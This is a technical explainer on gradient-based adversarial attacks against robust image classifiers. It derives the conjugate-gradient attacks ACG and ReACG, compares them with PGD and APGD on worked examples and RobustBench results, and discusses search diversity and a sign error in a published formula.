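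### Conjugate directions

The zigzag is wasteful because each step undoes what the last one achieved. The first step brings the slope along (−9, −9) to zero, but the second makes it nonzero again. A better second direction would keep that slope at zero.

Such directions are easy to test for when the loss is quadratic. Let A be the matrix of curvatures, and let ⟨p, q⟩ be the inner product of vectors p and q, the sum of the products of their matching components. Moving by t times p changes the gradient by −tAp, so it changes the slope along another direction q by −t⟨q, Ap⟩. If ⟨q, Ap⟩ is zero, the slope along q does not change. *Methods of Conjugate Gradients for Solving Linear Systems* (Hestenes and Stiefel, 1952) calls two such directions conjugate.

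In the example, the direction conjugate to (−9, −9) is (−9, 1), which points from (7.2, −0.8) to the peak. The table compares the two methods.

| Step | Steepest ascent | Loss | Conjugate gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (9, 1) | −45 | (9, 1) | −45 |
| 1 | (7.2, −0.8) | −28.8 | (7.2, −0.8) | −28.8 |
| 2 | (5.76, 0.64) | −18.4 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (4.61, −0.51) | −11.8 | | |
| 10 | (0.97, 0.11) | −0.5 | | |

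The same reasoning explains why n conjugate directions are enough to reach the peak of a single-peaked quadratic loss in n dimensions. Each exact line search brings the slope along its direction to zero, and later moves along conjugate directions keep it at zero. After n steps the slope is zero along n independent directions, so the whole gradient is zero, which happens only at the peak.

Hestenes and Stiefel worked on n linear equations in n unknowns, which is the same problem because the solution is also the point where a quadratic error function is smallest. They proved that the method finds this point in at most n steps if the computer makes no rounding errors. They also proved that the point reached after i steps minimizes the error function over the whole i-dimensional plane that the first i directions span, not just along the last line.

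An attack on a small colour image often has only 100 iterations to search 3,072 dimensions, so a guarantee of success within n steps would be of little use even if the loss were quadratic. On some problems, the method can make good progress in fewer steps. The textbook chapter *Conjugate Gradient Methods* explains that the method's performance depends on how the eigenvalues of A are distributed. For a quadratic loss, these eigenvalues are the curvatures along the axes of the ridge.

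### Getting the direction from two gradients

Finding a conjugate direction might seem to require A, which would have more than nine million entries for 3,072 pixel values. Two gradients provide enough information instead. Write g for the current gradient and g_prev for the one before the last move. On a quadratic loss, their difference y is exactly A times the last move, so a direction at right angles to y is conjugate to that move. The method finds one by adding a multiple of the previous search direction, s_prev, to the current gradient:

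y = g_prev − g

β = −⟨g, y⟩ / ⟨s_prev, y⟩

s = g + β · s_prev

The coefficient β has exactly the value that makes the new direction s orthogonal to y:

⟨s, y⟩ = ⟨g, y⟩ + β⟨s_prev, y⟩

= ⟨g, y⟩ − ⟨g, y⟩ = 0

In the two-input example, y is (−1.8, −16.2). The numerator of β is 103.68 and the denominator is 162, so β is 0.64. The new direction is (−12.96, 1.44), a multiple of (−9, 1). On a quadratic loss with exact line searches, each new direction is also conjugate to all the earlier ones, so the method does not need to store them.

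This formula for β is known as the Hestenes–Stiefel formula. Later researchers proposed others, and six of the classical formulas combine one of two numerators with one of three denominators:

| Denominator | Numerator −⟨g, y⟩ | Numerator ⟨g, g⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨s_prev, y⟩ | Hestenes–Stiefel | Dai–Yuan |
| ⟨g_prev, g_prev⟩ | Polak–Ribière–Polyak | Fletcher–Reeves |
| ⟨s_prev, g_prev⟩ | Liu–Storey | Conjugate descent |

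All six give 0.64 in the example and agree on any quadratic with exact line searches, but they can differ on other losses. *CG DESCENT* (2006) shows that an exact line search makes the Hestenes–Stiefel and Polak–Ribière–Polyak formulas equal even if the loss is not quadratic. Without an exact line search, only the Hestenes–Stiefel formula still guarantees that s is orthogonal to y, because the two-line proof above does not depend on the step length.

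### One run of ACG

Yamamura and colleagues put this search direction inside APGD's framework. Under an l∞ limit, a run works as follows:

1. Choose a starting point in the feasible region and compute the gradient there. This gradient is the first search direction s.
2. Move to x_next = Π(x + η · sign(s)), where η is the step size and Π is the projection.
3. Compute the loss and gradient at the new point. If the loss is the highest so far, store the point as the best.
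4. Subtract the new gradient from the previous one to get y.
5. Compute β with the Hestenes–Stiefel formula.
6. Set the new search direction to the gradient plus β times the previous search direction.
7. At each of APGD's checkpoints, apply APGD's test. If the test calls for a smaller step, halve η and go back to the best point, together with the search direction that led there.
8. Return to step 2 until the iteration budget runs out.

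Steps 4 to 6 only do arithmetic on vectors the attack already has, so an iteration still needs one forward pass and one backward pass. ACG has no separate momentum term and projects once per step, whereas APGD projects twice. Because ACG takes the sign after computing s, every pixel value with a nonzero component in s moves by the full η unless the projection limits the move.

The previous search direction contains earlier gradients, so s is a weighted sum of all the gradients since the start of the run. A gradient from three steps ago has a weight equal to the product of the last three values of β. MI-FGSM also adds up past gradients, but it uses a fixed decay factor, while ACG recomputes β at every iteration and β can be negative.

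When β is negative, the method subtracts a multiple of the previous search direction from the current gradient. Suppose one pixel value has a component of 0.2 in the current gradient and 0.5 in the previous search direction. If β is 1, its new component is 0.7, so the value increases. If β is −1, the new component is −0.3, so the value decreases even though its current gradient component is positive.

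β is undefined if the last move did not change the gradient, because y is then zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. This happens, for instance, when every pixel value is already at the edge of its range and the projection cancels the whole step. An implementation needs a rule for this case, such as setting β to zero.

### What the sign function undoes

The direction s is orthogonal to y, but ACG moves along sign(s), which usually is not. In the two-input example, s is (−12.96, 1.44) and its sign is (−1, 1). Taking the sign changes the inner product with y from zero to −14.4. The plain gradient (−7.2, 7.2) also has sign (−1, 1), so ACG's second step would be the same as PGD's with the same step size, and it would miss the peak that the conjugate gradient method reaches exactly. With thousands of pixel values, sign(s) can differ from the gradient's sign in many places, but nothing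 in the formula makes sign(s) conjugate to the last move.

Taking the sign of s also removes a more basic guarantee, that a small enough step inside the feasible region raises the loss. PGD has this guarantee because every term of ⟨g, sign(g)⟩ is positive or zero. In ACG, however, even a small step along sign(s) can lower the loss. The attack is still valid because ACG stores the best point it has visited.

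ACG doesn't meet the other conditions of the classical theory either. The loss of a neural network isn't quadratic, and ACG takes a step of preset length instead of searching along the direction for the point where the loss is highest. Hager and Zhang, in *A Survey of Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods*, describe these methods as algorithms for unconstrained problems, whereas an attack has to stay in the feasible region. So the convergence guarantees don't apply to ACG, and Yamamura and colleagues describe it only as "inspired by" the conjugate gradient method.

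Yamamura and colleagues give two reasons for borrowing from the conjugate gradient method. Ill-conditioned problems sometimes weaken attacks based on steepest ascent. They also hope that conjugate directions will make the search more varied and less likely to get stuck at a local maximum, and they put this reason first on their conference slides. The first reason is hard to rely on because the sign function discards the sizes that made the direction conjugate. The second needs only a direction that differs from the gradient in a useful way, even if it isn't conjugate, and experiments are needed to show whether ACG's direction does.

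### Choosing β by experiment

The theory does not determine which formula to use for β, so Yamamura and colleagues compared seven formulas on three models. On a network by Ding and colleagues, the Hestenes–Stiefel formula gave an ASR of 55.77%, while the other six gave between 44.87% and 52.78%.

These gaps are large for this field. For comparison, replacing PGD's fixed step with APGD's adaptive one lowered average robust accuracy by 0.84 points on the cross-entropy loss. Testing only the weakest formula for β could have made conjugate gradient attacks look ineffective, so a precise description of such an attack has to include the formula.

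The test supports the choice of the Hestenes–Stiefel formula, at least for this network, but it does not show that orthogonality to y is the reason. Without exact line searches, only this formula guarantees that orthogonality, and the sign function destroys it before the attack moves. Some of it may survive approximately in high dimensions, though the test did not measure that.

Yamamura and colleagues also tested ACG with negative values of β replaced by zero, a common safeguard in ordinary nonlinear optimisation that helps in proving convergence for some formulas. When β is zero, the previous direction drops out and s is the gradient. With this change, 30% to 41% of iterations became plain gradient steps, and most of ACG's advantage over APGD disappeared.

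So β is negative in roughly a third of iterations, and those iterations matter. This is good evidence that ACG is not just another form of momentum, because momentum with a positive coefficient always favours the direction of the last move, while ACG often pushes against it. The test doesn't show that pushing against the last direction is useful in itself, because setting β to zero also discards every earlier gradient. Testing a version that keeps the size of β but makes it positive would separate the two effects.

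### When β is too large

β can also become so large that the current gradient hardly matters. The denominator, ⟨s_prev, y⟩, measures how much the slope along the previous search direction has changed. If that slope has barely changed but the gradient has changed in other directions, β can be huge.

Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, measured the size of β in ACG. Averaged over 10,000 images, |β| was below 10 in several iterations but reached about 500 in others. Suppose that, for one pixel value, the gradient is 0.1 and the previous direction is 0.5. With β at 500, the previous direction contributes 250 to the new one, so the gradient's 0.1 cannot change which way the value moves.

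The 2024 paper concludes that successive directions are then likely to be the same and that the search may repeat itself. This is right when β is large and positive, as the pixel values keep moving the same way until they reach the edges of their ranges. A large negative β reverses nearly all the signs, so the attack steps back towards the point it has just left. Both cases waste an iteration, but it is less clear how often they occur for a typical image, because an average |β| of 500 could come from 1% of images with a |β| of 50,000.

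The authors' remedy is called Rescaling-ACG (ReACG), and it changes two parts of ACG. The first is the calculation of β:

1. Divide each component of the gradient by the matching component of the previous search direction, and average the absolute values. If this average is not smaller than |β|, keep β.
2. Otherwise, divide both gradients by their Euclidean lengths and compute a second coefficient from them with the same formula.
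3. Use the second coefficient if it is smaller in absolute value. If not, keep the original β.

The average in step 1 is roughly the size of β above which the previous direction outweighs the gradient. The test is crude because a few pixel values where the previous direction is close to zero can raise the average enough to prevent the correction, even if the previous direction, scaled by β, outweighs the gradient everywhere else.

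After step 3, ReACG combines the chosen coefficient with the original gradient, not the one scaled to length 1. So unless the original gradient has length 1, the new direction is no longer orthogonal to the change in gradient, even before the sign function is applied. ReACG gives up this property of the conjugate gradient method to get directions that vary more. In the paper's measurements, the correction reduced |β|, and the search points moved further at each iteration.

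### Later checkpoints

ReACG's second change concerns the checkpoints at which the attack may halve its step size. ReACG places the first one after 43% of the iteration budget, against 22% in APGD and ACG. Each later interval is shorter by 24% of the budget instead of 3%, and the minimum is 8% instead of 6%. For 100 iterations, the first interval is 43 steps and the second 19. Subtracting 24 again would give a negative length, so every later interval has the minimum of 8. The checkpoints are

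43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94

ReACG keeps its first step size almost twice as long as ACG does, which gives the attack more time to explore. It also has six checkpoints instead of eight, so its smallest possible step is four times as large as ACG's.

Yamamura and colleagues found these values with Optuna, a program that searches for good parameter settings. They ran ReACG with the margin loss on five CIFAR-10 networks and looked for settings that gave a low robust accuracy and a high average loss. The next table averages the robust accuracies they report for these networks. It includes one of the other settings the search found, with the first checkpoint after 69% of the budget.

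| First interval, reduction, minimum | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| 22%, 3%, 6% (APGD's values) | 51.96% | 51.85% |
| 43%, 24%, 8% (chosen for ReACG) | 51.90% | 51.70% |
| 69%, 69%, 5% | 51.99% | 51.70% |

Moving the first checkpoint from 43% to 69% of the budget makes almost no difference on either loss, so the exact values are not important. The gain on the margin loss is probably slightly overstated, because it was measured on the same networks used to choose the settings.

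### What the two changes add

The 2024 paper tests each change separately on nine networks, three each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Every attack had one run of 100 iterations, starting at the original image. The averages are:

| Attack | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
| ACG | 57.23% | 57.26% |
| ACG with corrected β | 57.20% | 57.15% |
| ACG with later checkpoints | 57.21% | 57.16% |
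| ReACG (both changes) | 57.19% | 57.03% |

With the DLR loss, each change lowers robust accuracy by about 0.1 points, and the two together lower it by 0.23. With the margin loss, the two together lower it by only 0.04 points. So although the very large values of β look worrying in theory, they seem to have weakened ACG only slightly in practice.

On the full set of 30 networks, ReACG left a lower robust accuracy than ACG on 27 with the margin loss and on 29 with DLR. The average gains were 0.12 and 0.22 points respectively, smallest on CIFAR-10 (0.04 and 0.16) and largest on ImageNet (0.20 and 0.27). The consistency of these gains is more persuasive than their size, since 0.2 points is ten of the 5,000 images used in the ImageNet tests. The largest exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Bai and colleagues that combines two networks. With the margin loss, ReACG left it at 70.10% and ACG at 69.78%.

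ReACG's advantage over ACG also depends on the iteration budget. On the CIFAR networks, ReACG was typically stronger up to about 200 iterations, but ACG was stronger from 400 upwards. On ImageNet, ReACG stayed ahead at every budget up to 1,000. ACG may do better in long CIFAR runs because it can still take smaller steps near the end. For the usual 100 iterations, ReACG is the better choice.

### A misplaced minus sign

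The two papers give formulas for β with opposite signs. In the notation above, the ACG paper has ⟨−g, y⟩ / ⟨s_prev, y⟩, while the 2024 paper has −⟨−g, y⟩ / ⟨s_prev, y⟩, which equals ⟨g, y⟩ / ⟨s_prev, y⟩.

The ACG paper's version is the one that follows from the derivation. The new direction is orthogonal to y only if β⟨s_prev, y⟩ cancels ⟨g, y⟩, which requires exactly one minus sign in β. The formula in *CG DESCENT* is for minimisation, so the attack's loss has to change sign, which turns the gradient into −g but leaves y unchanged. This also gives ⟨−g, y⟩ / ⟨s_prev, y⟩.

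The error would matter a lot in the classical method. In the two-input example, it changes β from 0.64 to −0.64 and the second direction from (−12.96, 1.44) to (−1.44, 12.96), which points almost straight across the ridge. An exact line search along this wrong direction raises the loss only from −28.8 to −25.2. Steepest ascent would have raised it to −18.4, and a search along the correct direction would have reached the peak.

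The extra sign is probably a slip in the printed text, because the 2024 paper presents the formula as ACG's own and does not mention a change. Anyone who implements either attack from that paper should remove the sign from both the ordinary and the rescaled coefficient. The mistake could be hard to notice because, as the step-by-step test of non-negative β shows, β takes both signs during a normal run, so a negative value would not by itself look wrong.

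## How the four search directions differ

The table compares the four attacks under an l∞ limit.

| Attack | Direction of a move | Memory of past steps | Step size | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Sign of the gradient | None | ε, once | Original image |
| PGD | Sign of the current gradient | None | Fixed, set by the user | Original image or a random point |
| APGD | Three quarters of a PGD move plus a quarter of the last move | Last move, best point | Starts at 2ε, may halve at checkpoints | Any point in the feasible region |
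| ACG | Sign of this sum: current gradient plus β times the previous search direction | Earlier gradients (through the search direction), best point | Same rule as APGD | Centre of the feasible region, then random points |

The centre of the feasible region differs from the original image only where a pixel value is within ε of black or white. With ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a pixel with value 4 can be changed to any value from 0 to 12, so ACG's first run starts it at the midpoint, 6.

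ACG, FGSM and APGD all make the same first move when they start from the original image, so they can differ only from the second gradient onwards.

### One small problem, four attacks

The following example is artificial. An input has two values, x₁ and x₂, the original is (0, 0) and ε is 1, so the feasible region is the square from −1 to 1 in both values. There are two wrong classes. Their logits, minus the correct class's logit, are

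q = 3 − ½[(x₁ − 3)² + 4(x₂ − 2)²]

r = 6x₁ − 6x₂ − 11

The margin loss is the larger of q and r, and an attack succeeds when it is above zero. These are the values at the start and at the four corners:

| Point | q | r | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −9.5 | −11 | −9.5 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | −11 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −7 | −23 | −7 |
| (−1, −1) | −23 | −11 | −11 |
| (1, −1) | −17 | 1 | 1 |

The class corresponding to q leads at the start, but q is negative throughout the square. All the adversarial examples belong to the other class and lie in a triangle at the corner (1, −1) that covers about 0.35% of the square.

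**FGSM.** The gradient at the start is (3, 8). Both components are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the loss is −1 and the attack fails.

**PGD.** The slopes of q are positive throughout the square, so PGD keeps raising both values. With a step size of 0.25, it reaches (1, 1) after four steps. Every later step leaves the square, and projection returns the point to (1, 1).

**APGD.** The first step goes to (2, 2), and projection brings it back to (1, 1). After projection, the next PGD step leaves the point at (1, 1). Momentum adds a quarter of the previous move, which gives (1.25, 1.25), and the second projection brings the point back to (1, 1). Halving the step size doesn't help, because APGD then returns to its best point, which is this corner.

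**ACG.** The first step also ends at (1, 1). The gradient there is (2, 4) and the previous search direction is (3, 8), so

y = (3, 8) − (2, 4) = (1, 4)

β = −(2·1 + 4·4) / (3·1 + 8·4) = −18/35

s = (2, 4) − (18/35)(3, 8) ≈ (0.457, −0.114)

The second component is now negative. ACG's step goes to (3, −1), and projection moves that point to (1, −1), where r is 1 and the attack has succeeded using two gradients.

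### Why the second value turned back

Between the two points, the slope in x₁ fell from 3 to 2, or 67% of its earlier size, and the slope in x₂ fell from 8 to 4, or 50%. The size of β, about 51%, is a weighted average of these two percentages. It therefore lies between them, and x₂, whose slope shrank more, changes direction.

The same thing happens with thousands of pixel values. If every slope has kept its sign but become smaller after ACG's first step, PGD would keep moving every pixel value in the same direction. In ACG, −β is a weighted average of the fractions of their earlier size that the slopes have kept. At least one pixel value must therefore turn back, unless all the slopes have shrunk in the same proportion.

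If β can't go below zero, ACG can't leave the corner this way. With β = 0, the search direction at (1, 1) is the gradient (2, 4), which keeps the attack in the corner. The gradient no longer changes, so y is zero, β stays at zero and the attack doesn't move again.

Luck also helped ACG. Both gradients came from q, so the step was calculated without any information about r. If the adversarial examples had been at (−1, 1) instead, the same step would have taken ACG to a point with a very low loss. The conjugate direction moved ACG out of a corner where it could make no more progress, and another class happened to be within reach on the other side.

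PGD can also succeed from a different starting point. At (0.5, −0.5), r is −5 and q is about −12.6. Because r is larger, PGD follows its gradient, (6, −6), straight to (1, −1), which is an adversarial example. The value of r is larger than q on about 45% of the square, and PGD succeeds from any start in that part, so with five random starts it would find an adversarial example about 95% of the time.

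The same trap appears in Gowal and colleagues' example with one input value, where the result also depended on which wrong class led at the start. ACG needs at least two input values to escape it, because with only one, its formula always gives a second direction of zero. In Gowal and colleagues' simulations, PGD got stuck more often when fewer wrong classes were within reach. Good classifiers typically have few wrong classes within reach, so the trap may matter most on the models people most want to test. The two-variable example shows how ACG can escape, but not how often this happens in a real network.

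### How often the leading wrong class changes

Yamamura and colleagues tracked the leading wrong class while attacking their CIFAR-10 models with the margin loss. It changed at least once for 42.47% of inputs under ACG and 1.36% under APGD. The average was 2.14 changes per input for ACG and 0.02 for APGD.

They also compared the classes that led at the end of the two attacks:

| Outcome | Share of images | Different final class in ACG and APGD |
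|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeeded | 42.27% | 6.18% |
| Only APGD succeeded | 0.06% | 11.96% |
| Only ACG succeeded | 0.68% | 96.14% |
| Neither succeeded | 56.99% | 6.05% |

Where only ACG succeeded, it had nearly always attacked a different class. The association is strong even after allowing for how often the final classes differ in general. Among the images that APGD failed on, ACG succeeded on roughly 16% of those where it ended on another class, and on about 0.05% of those where it ended on the same one. (These two figures are approximate, because the published percentages are averages over models.)

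Most of ACG's changes of class were later reversed, however. The leading class changed at some point for 42% of inputs, but ACG and APGD ended on different classes for only about 7%.

The 96.14% figure is perhaps more informative about APGD than about ACG. If APGD often failed to climb far enough towards the class it was targeting, ACG should have beaten it fairly often on that same class, but it almost never did. APGD seems to climb well enough, and its failures here come mainly from targeting the wrong class.

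Results from targeted attacks support the same conclusion. On a CIFAR-10 network by Ding and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 50.26% with untargeted APGD on the DLR loss and 41.74% with the targeted version. The targeted version's extra runs probably explain a small part of the gap.

### Longer moves, less lost to projection

Yamamura and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between successive search points and found that ACG moved further per iteration than APGD. To estimate how much of each step was wasted, they divided the distance that projection took back by the distance the attack actually moved. This ratio was higher for APGD.

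In the two-variable example, an APGD step of size 2 from (1, 1) leads to (3, 3) before projection. Projection undoes the whole step, a distance of 2.83, so the attack doesn't move. ACG steps from the same point to (3, −1). Projection undoes a distance of 2 and the attack moves a distance of 2, so its ratio is 1.

Yamamura and colleagues suggest that APGD's search points lie near the boundary of the feasible region and that its steps keep pointing outwards, which is natural if the nearest local maximum is outside. In the example, the maximum is outside the region, at (3, 2). Doldo and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the cycles they found in PGD.

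While the step size is 2ε, the distance ACG moves in a step depends mostly on how many pixel values reverse direction. Each pixel value with a nonzero component in the search direction ends every step at one edge of its range, so on the next step it either stays there or crosses the whole range. With ε = 8/255, if n values cross and none is close to black or white, the distance is (16/255)√n. That gives 0.63 for 100 reversals and 3.48 if all 3,072 values of a small colour image reverse.

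### The Diversity Index

Long moves don't guarantee a wide search. An attack that jumps back and forth between two distant points moves a long way at every step but only ever visits two places. Yamamura and colleagues therefore proposed the Diversity Index, which measures whether recent search points form clusters:

1. Take the last ten search points.
2. Choose a distance θ and link every pair of points that are at most θ apart.
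3. For each point, find the share of pairs of its neighbours that are also linked to each other. The average over all points is the clustering coefficient C(θ).
4. Average 1 − C(θ) over all values of θ from 0 to M, the largest distance between any two points in the feasible region.

The index lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means fewer clusters.

As a small drawing, imagine six dots on a line at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with M = 10. If θ is below 2, there are no links. From 2 up to 4, links join only adjacent dots, so no dot has two neighbours that are linked to each other, and C is 0. As θ grows, more and more triangles appear:

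| Linking distance θ | 1 − C, evenly spaced dots |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.28 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.16 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.07 |

The average over all θ is 0.5. If three of the dots are moved together at 0 and the other three at 10, even a tiny θ links each group into a triangle, so C is 1 for almost every θ and the index is close to 0.

In step 3, the drawing uses 0 for a dot with fewer than two neighbours. The published formula gives zero divided by zero in that case, but using 0 agrees with the paper's pictures, in which scattered points have a high index.

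For each dataset, Yamamura and colleagues plotted the index for the model on which the two attacks' success rates differed most. ACG's index was higher than APGD's during the search, especially while the step size was large. APGD's index was already low in the early iterations and fell gradually as the run went on, so APGD does move from a wider search to a more local one, as Croce and Hein intended. Yamamura and colleagues say in their conference slides that ACG is better at searching widely and APGD is better at searching locally.

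The index measures how spread out the inputs are, not whether the attack tries different classes. If ACG alternated between (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the two-variable example, its ten latest points would form two tight clusters and the index would be 0, even though the leading class would change at every step. An attack's points could also be spread widely across the feasible region while the same wrong class led throughout.

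### Does diversity cause the extra successes?

So far the evidence is that ACG's search is more varied and its attacks succeed more often. To find out when ACG's directions matter, Yamamura and colleagues changed the direction rule partway through a run. They used the network by Ding and colleagues, the margin loss and five runs of 100 iterations. Some attacks began with APGD's gradient direction and changed to ACG's conjugate direction when the step size fell to a given value. Others did the reverse. The table gives the attack success rates (ASR).

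| Step size at the change | Gradient first, conjugate after | Conjugate first, gradient after |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 50.85% | 55.77% |
| ε/2 | 49.70% | 55.84% |
| ε/4 | 49.66% | 55.80% |
| ε/8 | 49.66% | 55.80% |
| ε/16 | 49.67% | 55.78% |

Unmodified APGD reached 49.67% and unmodified ACG 55.77%, a difference of 6.10 percentage points. Using conjugate directions only while the step size was 2ε therefore gave the full benefit. Using them only after the step size fell below 2ε gave 1.18 points, and using them only from ε/2 downwards gave practically nothing.

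The first phase lasts at least 22 iterations and ends with a return to the best point. So the early conjugate steps seem to help by finding a better point to continue from, after which the gradient direction works just as well. The two-variable example is similar. From (1, 1), x₂ has to fall below about 0.15 before r leads, so a single step of ε is long enough to reach the other class's region, but a step of ε/2 isn't.

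This is good evidence that early conjugate directions cause the extra successes on this network, but weaker evidence about diversity, because changing the direction rule also changes the length of the moves and the amount lost to projection. This network is also a poor basis for generalising, since ACG's lead on it was about five times as large as on any other model in the study.

The Diversity Index was only loosely related to attack success in this test. Switching early from gradient to conjugate directions raised the index but recovered only a small part of ACG's advantage. The opposite switch lowered the index without lowering the ASR, so any benefit from diversity would come at the beginning of a run.

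Replacing negative values of β with zero removed most of ACG's advantage and also lowered the index. This is consistent with the diversity explanation, but also with any other explanation in which the negative values are useful.

The exception was a CIFAR-100 network by Addepalli and colleagues, on which APGD beat ACG by about 0.2 percentage points with the margin loss. Yamamura and colleagues conclude that this network required a more local search, so extra diversity didn't help. Their measurements don't support that conclusion very well. ACG's diversity index was lower on this network than on two others, while APGD's was higher, so APGD's win favours diversity, if anything. But the gap is only about 20 images, and ACG was ahead on the same network with the DLR loss, so this result is weak evidence either way.

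ReACG, the later version of ACG, comes closer to a deliberate test. Yamamura and colleagues built it on the hypothesis that longer moves would lead an attack to try more classes. ReACG did move further than ACG, and fewer images had only one leading wrong class during the whole attack. More images had over two, and the maximum was higher. Trying more classes came with a stronger attack, but the gains over ACG were small, possibly because ACG had already found most of the images on which an attack could reach another class.

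Three models by Bai and colleagues, each combining two networks, are better counterexamples than the one by Addepalli and colleagues. With the margin loss, APGD left a lower robust accuracy than either ACG or ReACG on all three. On the CIFAR-10 model, APGD was the strongest attack, leaving a robust accuracy of 69.42%, followed by ACG and then ReACG, which is the reverse of the order that the diversity hypothesis predicts. ReACG still broke some images there that APGD did not, so running both attacks would have found more adversarial examples than running either alone.

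An experiment on PGD provides the clearest evidence that diversity can cause success. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, changed only how PGD chooses its starting points. For each restart, their method gives every logit a new random weight between −1 and 1, takes two sign steps that raise the weighted sum, and starts PGD from there. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the logits at two starting points was 6.41, compared with 0.38 for ordinary random starts.

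The two extra steps came out of PGD's budget, so the total number of steps stayed the same. With 20 steps and 20 restarts, they lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network, and only from 90.31% to 90.21% on an MNIST network. A head start is unlikely to explain the drop, because the extra steps use random weights and so don't systematically push towards an error. Two ordinary PGD steps also left the starting points almost as close together as before, with an average distance of 0.43.

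With better settings, Tashiro and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 44.00% using 3,000 steps per image. Gowal and colleagues had needed 180,000 steps to reach 44.03% by targeting each class in turn, so varying the outputs can apparently replace much of the systematic targeting.

That result concerns diversity between runs, whereas ACG's diversity arises within a run, so it makes the diversity explanation for ACG plausible but doesn't prove it. A more direct test would run ACG and APGD on targeted losses, targeting each wrong class in turn, with the same number of iterations for both attacks. Neither attack could then gain by switching class, so if class switching explains ACG's lead, most of that lead should disappear. Yamamura and colleagues evaluated only untargeted attacks, so they did not test this.

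## APGD and ACG measured against each other

The 2022 ACG paper compared ACG with APGD on 64 models from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers built to resist attacks. Both attacks were tested under l∞ limits with 100 iterations per run, using one run per image and then five. With the margin loss, ACG had the higher success rate on every model except the CIFAR-100 network by Addepalli and colleagues. With the DLR loss, it had the higher rate on all 64.

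With the margin loss, ACG usually left robust accuracy only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points lower than APGD did, or 20 to 120 images on a CIFAR test set. This is still a respectable gain, since APGD's median advantage over a well-tuned PGD was 0.25 points with the cross-entropy loss. The main outlier was the network by Ding and colleagues, where ACG led by 6.10 points.

### One run against five

On about three quarters of the 64 models, a single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD. The two attacks took nearly the same time per run. Five runs of APGD computed up to 500 gradients per image, compared with 100 for one run of ACG.

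The saving in computing time can be less than fivefold, because each later run only has to attack the images that earlier runs failed to break. Carmon and colleagues' model classifies about 90% of images correctly when they are clean, and about 62% after one run of APGD on cross-entropy. An implementation that skips broken images would therefore need a little under four times as much computation for five runs as for one, so ACG's saving would still be large.

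The result also suggests that restarts are a rather weak way to widen a search. Yamamura et al. reach the same conclusion from their own experiments in *Appropriate Balance of Diversification and Intensification Improves Performance and Efficiency*. Their later attack varies the search direction, the loss and the target class. They report that it beat recently proposed attacks on around 88% of 41 convolutional models and on all ten models in a more advanced set that included transformers. ACG's lead author seems to have treated the conjugate direction as one of several useful components.

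A tester with 500 iterations available can also make one long run instead of five runs of 100. Either way, ACG takes at least 110 steps at its largest size, 2ε, because the first checkpoint comes after 22% of a run: 110 steps in the long run, or 22 in each of the short ones. The five short runs then refine five separate candidates, while the long run continues a single search with five times as many iterations between checkpoints.

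Whether ACG or its successor ReACG is the stronger attack can depend on how the tester splits the iteration budget. In their 2024 study, Yamamura and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell as they added random restarts, and that ReACG kept its lead over ACG. In a single long run on CIFAR models, however, unmodified ACG was typically stronger from about 400 iterations. So with 500 iterations on a CIFAR model, ReACG has the advantage if the tester splits them into five runs, and ACG does if the tester uses them all in one.

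### Thirty newer models

The 2024 study better shows how the attacks perform on strong defences. Yamamura and colleagues took the top ten models for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet from the RobustBench leaderboard as of 1 October 2023. They ran APGD, ACG and ReACG once each for 100 iterations, starting from the original image, so random starting points did not affect the ranking of the attacks.

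The table gives robust accuracies for eight of the 30 models under the margin loss. The last two columns give APGD's robust accuracy minus ACG's, in percentage points, so a negative number means APGD was the stronger attack.

| Model | Dataset | APGD | ACG | ReACG | ACG's lead, margin | ACG's lead, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 71.92% | 71.66% | 71.60% | 0.26 | 0.46 |
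| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 67.75% | 67.26% | 67.19% | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| Bai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 69.42% | 69.78% | 70.10% | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues, larger network | CIFAR-100 | 43.84% | 43.55% | 43.47% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 36.75% | 36.15% | 35.88% | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Bai and colleagues, first | CIFAR-100 | 40.70% | 41.64% | 41.60% | −0.94 | −0.82 |
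| Singh and colleagues, ViT-B | ImageNet | 56.74% | 56.04% | 55.78% | 0.70 | 1.08 |
| Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 59.16% | 58.80% | 58.70% | 0.36 | 1.10 |

ReACG left the lowest robust accuracy of the three attacks on 25 of the 30 models with the margin loss and on 28 with DLR. The paper's claim of a 90% win rate with the margin loss is true against each of the other two attacks separately, because ReACG beat APGD on 27 models and ACG on a different 27. Of the five models where ReACG fell short with the margin loss, ACG did better on two, by three images each, and APGD did better on the other three, the models by Bai and colleagues.

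ACG itself beat APGD with the margin loss on every model except those three. Its lead on the other 27 ranged from 0.17 to 0.70 points. This consistency is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than 27 independent tests would be, because all ten ImageNet models come from three research groups and 15 of the 20 CIFAR models are wide residual networks.

Excluding the models by Bai and colleagues, ACG's average lead over APGD was 0.28 points on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 0.43 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 0.57 on ImageNet (1,000 classes). The lead grew with the number of classes, which fits the idea that ACG gains by reaching wrong classes that APGD doesn't try, since a model with more classes has more wrong classes to reach.

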